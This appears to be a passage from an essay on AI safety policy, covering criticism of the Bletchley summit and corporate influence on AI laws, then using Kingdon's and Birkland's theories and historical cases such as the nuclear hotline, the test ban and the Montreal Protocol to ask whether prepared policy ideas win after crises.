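Many civil society groups objected to the Bletchley summit's narrow focus on the most advanced models. They feared that politicians were neglecting discrimination, job losses and surveillance, and CSIS reports that some said powerful corporations were using the summit to co-opt AI safety. Most of the groups in London for the summit had no invitation, so they met separately at the British Library. Vice President Kamala Harris took up part of their complaint in a speech that day, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his healthcare plan.

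The charge is truer of the guest list than of the laws. Most of the EU's AI Act concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and Biden's order also dealt with civil rights and workers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Warnings of catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. The experiments could not measure whether such warnings drew ministers' and funders' limited time and money away from those harms.

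According to Rachovitsa, fairness work also suffered when governments lost interest in safety. The American standards institute told scientists who worked with it to drop "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" along with "AI safety", and the British institute removed references to "societal impacts" from its public materials. If concern about catastrophic risk had been holding fairness work back, that work should have benefited instead. The two causes may have competed for attention in 2023, but they had opponents in common by 2025.

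The complaint about corporate power is better supported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether an industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Defenders reply that the state laws place their main duties on the largest developers, so the laws do little to protect those companies from small competitors. Parts of the industry have also fought regulation. Fortune describes lobbying by Leading the Future, a political action committee in which OpenAI's head of global affairs is considered influential.

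Not all the companies wanted these laws, but they had considerable influence over what the laws require. They employed many of the people who first proposed the ideas, and they still write the frameworks and decide how much of each outside assessment to make public.

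## Prepared ideas and the events that brought them into use

Like AI safety researchers, other experts have waited with a proposal ready until a crisis or surprise made officials want it. A popular lesson is that experts should use the quiet years to prepare, so that their ideas are available when officials look for them. This lesson rests largely on two bodies of research, one on how governments choose what to work on and the other on what they do after disasters.

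### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. According to SuperSummary's guide to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. He also used 23 case studies.

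*Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains the three "streams" that Kingdon described, which run largely independently of one another. Problems compete for officials' attention, and very few get it. Specialists develop proposals slowly, revising each other's ideas and getting used to them, a process Kingdon called "softening". Politics shifts on its own timetable, with elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the national mood. A policy window is the short period when all three streams coincide and a new rule can pass.

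Attention to a problem shifts faster than anyone can design a good policy, so a proposal usually has to exist before the attention arrives. Suppose engineers have spent six years working out an inspection scheme for old dams, and a dam fails in April. A minister who must announce something by July can adopt their scheme but has no time to commission another. If the dam fails just after an election won by a party that opposes regulation, the same scheme may not be adopted. Kingdon called people who promote such proposals "policy entrepreneurs" and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

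The theory is popular partly because it is easy to apply. Cairney and Jones complain that a researcher can publish a case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters, without testing any hypothesis. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, of which 334 applied it. They also describe a recent effort to agree on hypotheses and test them, which may make the theory easier to prove wrong.

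### What disasters do to policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a crisis or disaster, that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon noticed that such events matter more in some fields than in others. They matter more in aviation than in road safety, because a plane crash kills many people in one place, while road accidents kill more people overall but only a few at a time. His interviewees mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a crash in Chicago that year and a mid-air collision over San Diego the year before.

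The political scientist Thomas Birkland turned this observation into a research programme. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's death toll, the property it destroyed and the number of people it might reasonably affect, then measured how much attention to the subject changed. He generally looked for effects within two years.

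Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes is the best evidence that an organised group matters. Seismologists and engineers had formed a professional community, and when an earthquake struck they brought Congress ideas for reducing the damage from the next one. Hurricanes also got attention, but they had no comparable group, and hearings about them dealt mostly with relief for the victims.

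*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper, argues that events such as disasters often multiply the explanations on offer. Birkland had originally expected a disaster to make its causes clearer and so narrow the argument, but he withdrew that claim in this paper. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded youth programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it could easily pass. Over time the range of ideas narrows, and groups that oppose any change often need only wait until attention fades.

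People can also credit an event with a change that was already under way. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that the growth of American nuclear power had effectively ended by 1974, although many people think the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended it.

A broader study suggests that disasters often fail to improve policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used data from 85 countries that had graded their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk. It compared the floods, storms and other events of 2007 to 2011 with the change in each country's grades by 2011 to 2015. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with worse disasters made no more progress than the others, and possibly slightly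 less.

Governments may grade their own work too generously, and an average of 22 activities can hide the effect of one important law. The study also did not record whether any experts had a proposal ready. Chile and Japan may be worth comparing on this point, because both are rich and both suffered unusually deadly disasters in those years, yet Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

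### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took as long as seven hours, TIME reported the following spring. The two governments agreed on a direct line eight months after the crisis. By then the idea was at least five years old. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) dates the first unsuccessful attempt at such a line to 1958 or earlier. The commentary published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the line traces the need for it back to work on surprise attack and accidental war.

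Schelling was among those who promoted the hotline before the crisis, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. He credited a novel, *Red Alert*, with making the governments more aware of its value. A magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had urged the idea on both presidential candidates in 1960. The hotline was therefore not the arms control experts' idea alone, though they had explained especially well why a government might start a war by misreading its opponent.

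The proposal had also entered disarmament negotiations. In April 1962, six months before the crisis, the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty, according to FAS's *Hotline*. In July the Soviet Union added better communications to its own plan, but would not separate them from the rest of it. Both plans called for complete disarmament and had little chance of being adopted, so the hotline had little chance while it was tied to them.

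The Cuban missile crisis led the American and Soviet governments to take up the idea of a direct line between them. In December 1962 the Americans submitted a paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Soviet Union accepted the direct line in April 1963, the governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. It was easy to agree on because it cost little, took away no weapons and required no inspectors. It did not guarantee calm. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the leaders exchanged twenty messages over it, and the Soviet premier used some of them to make threats.

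### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The crisis explains less about the test ban that followed in August 1963. Soviet leaders had called for a ban since the mid-1950s. In the summer of 1958, the Conference of Experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Formal talks began that October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how they then stalled over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and Khrushchev thought they would be spies.

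The obvious fallback from a comprehensive test ban was to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allow them underground. American negotiators suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The basic proposal behind the 1963 treaty had therefore been available for more than three years before the Cuban missile crisis.

After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments first tried again for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), an official American history, calls this a political concession, but it only restored roughly what Soviet negotiators had accepted before they withdrew the offer in late 1961. The Americans had once wanted twenty inspections and now thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

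Khrushchev kept rejecting the partial ban until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev greatly admired. In East Berlin in July, Khrushchev publicly offered a partial ban. The idea then got considerably more serious attention in Washington, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963). By then Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which was working on a bomb and opposed the treaty. A ban would isolate China, and Kennedy hoped it would slow the Chinese programme.

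Public fear of fallout had also been building for years. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. The missile crisis made both leaders more eager to reach some agreement, but it probably would not have produced this treaty without the fear of fallout and the quarrel with China.

The political opening also favoured the weaker of two prepared ideas, a partial ban on nuclear tests rather than a complete one. Supporters of a complete ban had wanted to slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. The partial ban ended American and Soviet tests in the open air, which benefited public health, but it made underground testing routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who opposed a complete ban, accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing. Their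 preferences shaped the treaty at least as much as the scientists' did.

### Ozone

In June 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

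The UN's environment programme began work on ozone in 1975, as Franz recounts, and set up a programme to protect the ozone layer in 1977. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But the scientific case seemed to weaken as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories could meet without producing less. The delegates could not agree, so they decided to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol by 1987.

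In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted such a loss. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the hole was decisive, although the sequence of events makes it look that way. His 1991 memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy*, described the protocol as a precaution against unproven dangers. The delegates knew about the hole, but scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine was to blame, so the discussions were based on models that could not account for it. The aircraft expedition that largely settled the question was still under way when the delegates met in Montreal. Haas, writing about ozone in his own special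 issue, gave much of the credit for the protocol to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the American government and the UN.

Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole mattered, although negotiators had formally set it aside, because it made the worst case easier to imagine and so made precaution seem more reasonable. The negotiating record gives her argument some support. In March 1985 the delegates could not agree on any limit, and thirty months later they accepted a 50% cut, even though the models they used predicted modest losses.

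Industry's position had also changed by September 1986, when DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified them. An American company had good reason to prefer a worldwide rule, since Congress or the courts might otherwise have imposed one on American firms alone. This shift is consistent with the interest-based theory of environmental policy. DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is harder to explain with that theory. The company first refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A NASA-led panel then reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too and that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. Within weeks of its refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

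The resolution of March 1985 is the strongest evidence that the earlier expert work had an effect. In it, governments committed themselves to negotiate limits by a target date, before anyone outside Farman's group knew about the ozone hole. Without its discovery, governments would probably still have agreed to some kind of protocol around 1987, perhaps with a freeze or a smaller cut. The effect of the discovery is clearer in 1990, when the cause of the hole had been established and governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000.

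### How far drought and ozone carried climate

Franz lists extreme weather in the United States and the Montreal Protocol on ozone among the developments that helped put climate change on the international agenda. But the plan for the IPCC predates both the US drought and the protocol, so neither can explain that plan.

The drought gave climate change an audience, most famously for Hansen's testimony that June. Over the next eighteen months the subject reached the UN General Assembly, a summit of the seven largest Western economies and a conference of ministers in the Netherlands. It therefore met Kingdon's test for an item on the agenda, which is that people in and close to government pay it serious attention. The drought was poor evidence of warming, though, which shows that an event can focus attention on a real problem that did not cause it. Kevin Trenberth and other meteorologists soon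 traced the drought mainly to unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific.

The ozone case had a more lasting effect than the drought because it gave diplomats a method, which was to sign a general convention first and add a protocol with numerical limits later. Climate negotiators did the same in 1992 and 1997. But the drought had ended long before they discussed binding limits, and the ozone method worked best for a product that a few companies made and could replace. The two events got governments to negotiate sooner but did little to make them cut emissions.

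### Rules without a disaster

Scientists secured rules for recombinant DNA research within two years of their public letter, although nobody had been hurt. They didn't need a disaster to prompt the rules because they could stop their own experiments and a single agency funded most of the work. No disaster prompted the ABM Treaty either.

Solar geoengineering has had neither a disaster nor a funder with that much control, and after seventeen years no national government has made the Oxford Principles binding. The few rules officials have announced often followed a local surprise, such as the unannounced releases in Mexico and Alaska. Mexico and the Kenai borough did not need the Oxford Principles to decide that they should be consulted.

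| Idea | On record by | Trigger | Rule | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic materials | 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None on the lines proposed | – |
| Direct line between leaders | 1958 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 5 |
| Test ban that exempts underground tests | 1959 | The same crisis, with fallout and China | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 4 |
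| Limits on missile defence | 1960 | No disaster | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 12 |
| Limits on CFCs | 1974 | Ozone hole, May 1985 (disputed) | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 |
| Safety rules for recombinant DNA | 1974 | No disaster; the scientists' own letter | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 |
| Climate treaty | 1985 | Drought of 1988 and the ozone agreement | Climate convention, 1992 | 7 |
| Oxford Principles | 2009 | None so far | None | 17 so far |
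| Official tests of advanced AI models | 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 3 |

Ideas took 4 to 13 years to become rules when a frightening event preceded the change, and 2 to 12 years when none did. Seven cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, especially since the length of the wait depends on which version of an idea one counts. For example, the idea of a test ban of any kind dates from the mid-1950s, and counting from then would double the wait in that case.

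### Whether prepared ideas win

The plan for atomic control failed even though it followed Hiroshima, one of the largest focusing events in history. Preparation and a major event together are therefore not enough to guarantee that a plan succeeds.

After a crisis, lawmakers may also adopt a proposal because it is ready, even if it has little to do with what went wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. Birkland calls it a textbook case of a prepared proposal, since the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The national commission on the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004. It directed relatively little of its criticism at the lax airport security that had let the hijackers board with weapons.

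A proposal can also resemble a later rule by chance. If a field has produced 40 distinct proposals, and each has an independent 5% chance of resembling whatever rule eventually passes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Birkland admits a related problem with studying events, since nobody can say how "focal" an event was until its effects have appeared, and researchers tend to choose fields where disasters are common.

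To test this fairly, researchers would have to list the proposals before each event and count the events that changed nothing. Suppose they followed 100 disasters of similar size for five years. Experts had already published a detailed proposal in 50 cases, and 10 of those led to a new rule. If 10 of the other 50 did too, preparation made no difference to whether governments acted, although each of the first 10 would make a persuasive story that it did. Preparation might still have improved the rules, so the researchers would also have to compare how long the rules lasted and how well they worked. If the cases without a prior proposal did as well on all three measures, the claim that prepared ideas have an advantage would be false.

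The case for preparation would also be weaker if most of the successful texts had been written after the event by people with no earlier proposal, but the hotline and the partial test ban had both been proposed before October 1962. Birkland's study of earthquakes and hurricanes comes closest to the full comparison. It supports the case for preparation, though the two kinds of disaster differ in many ways besides the experts who study them.
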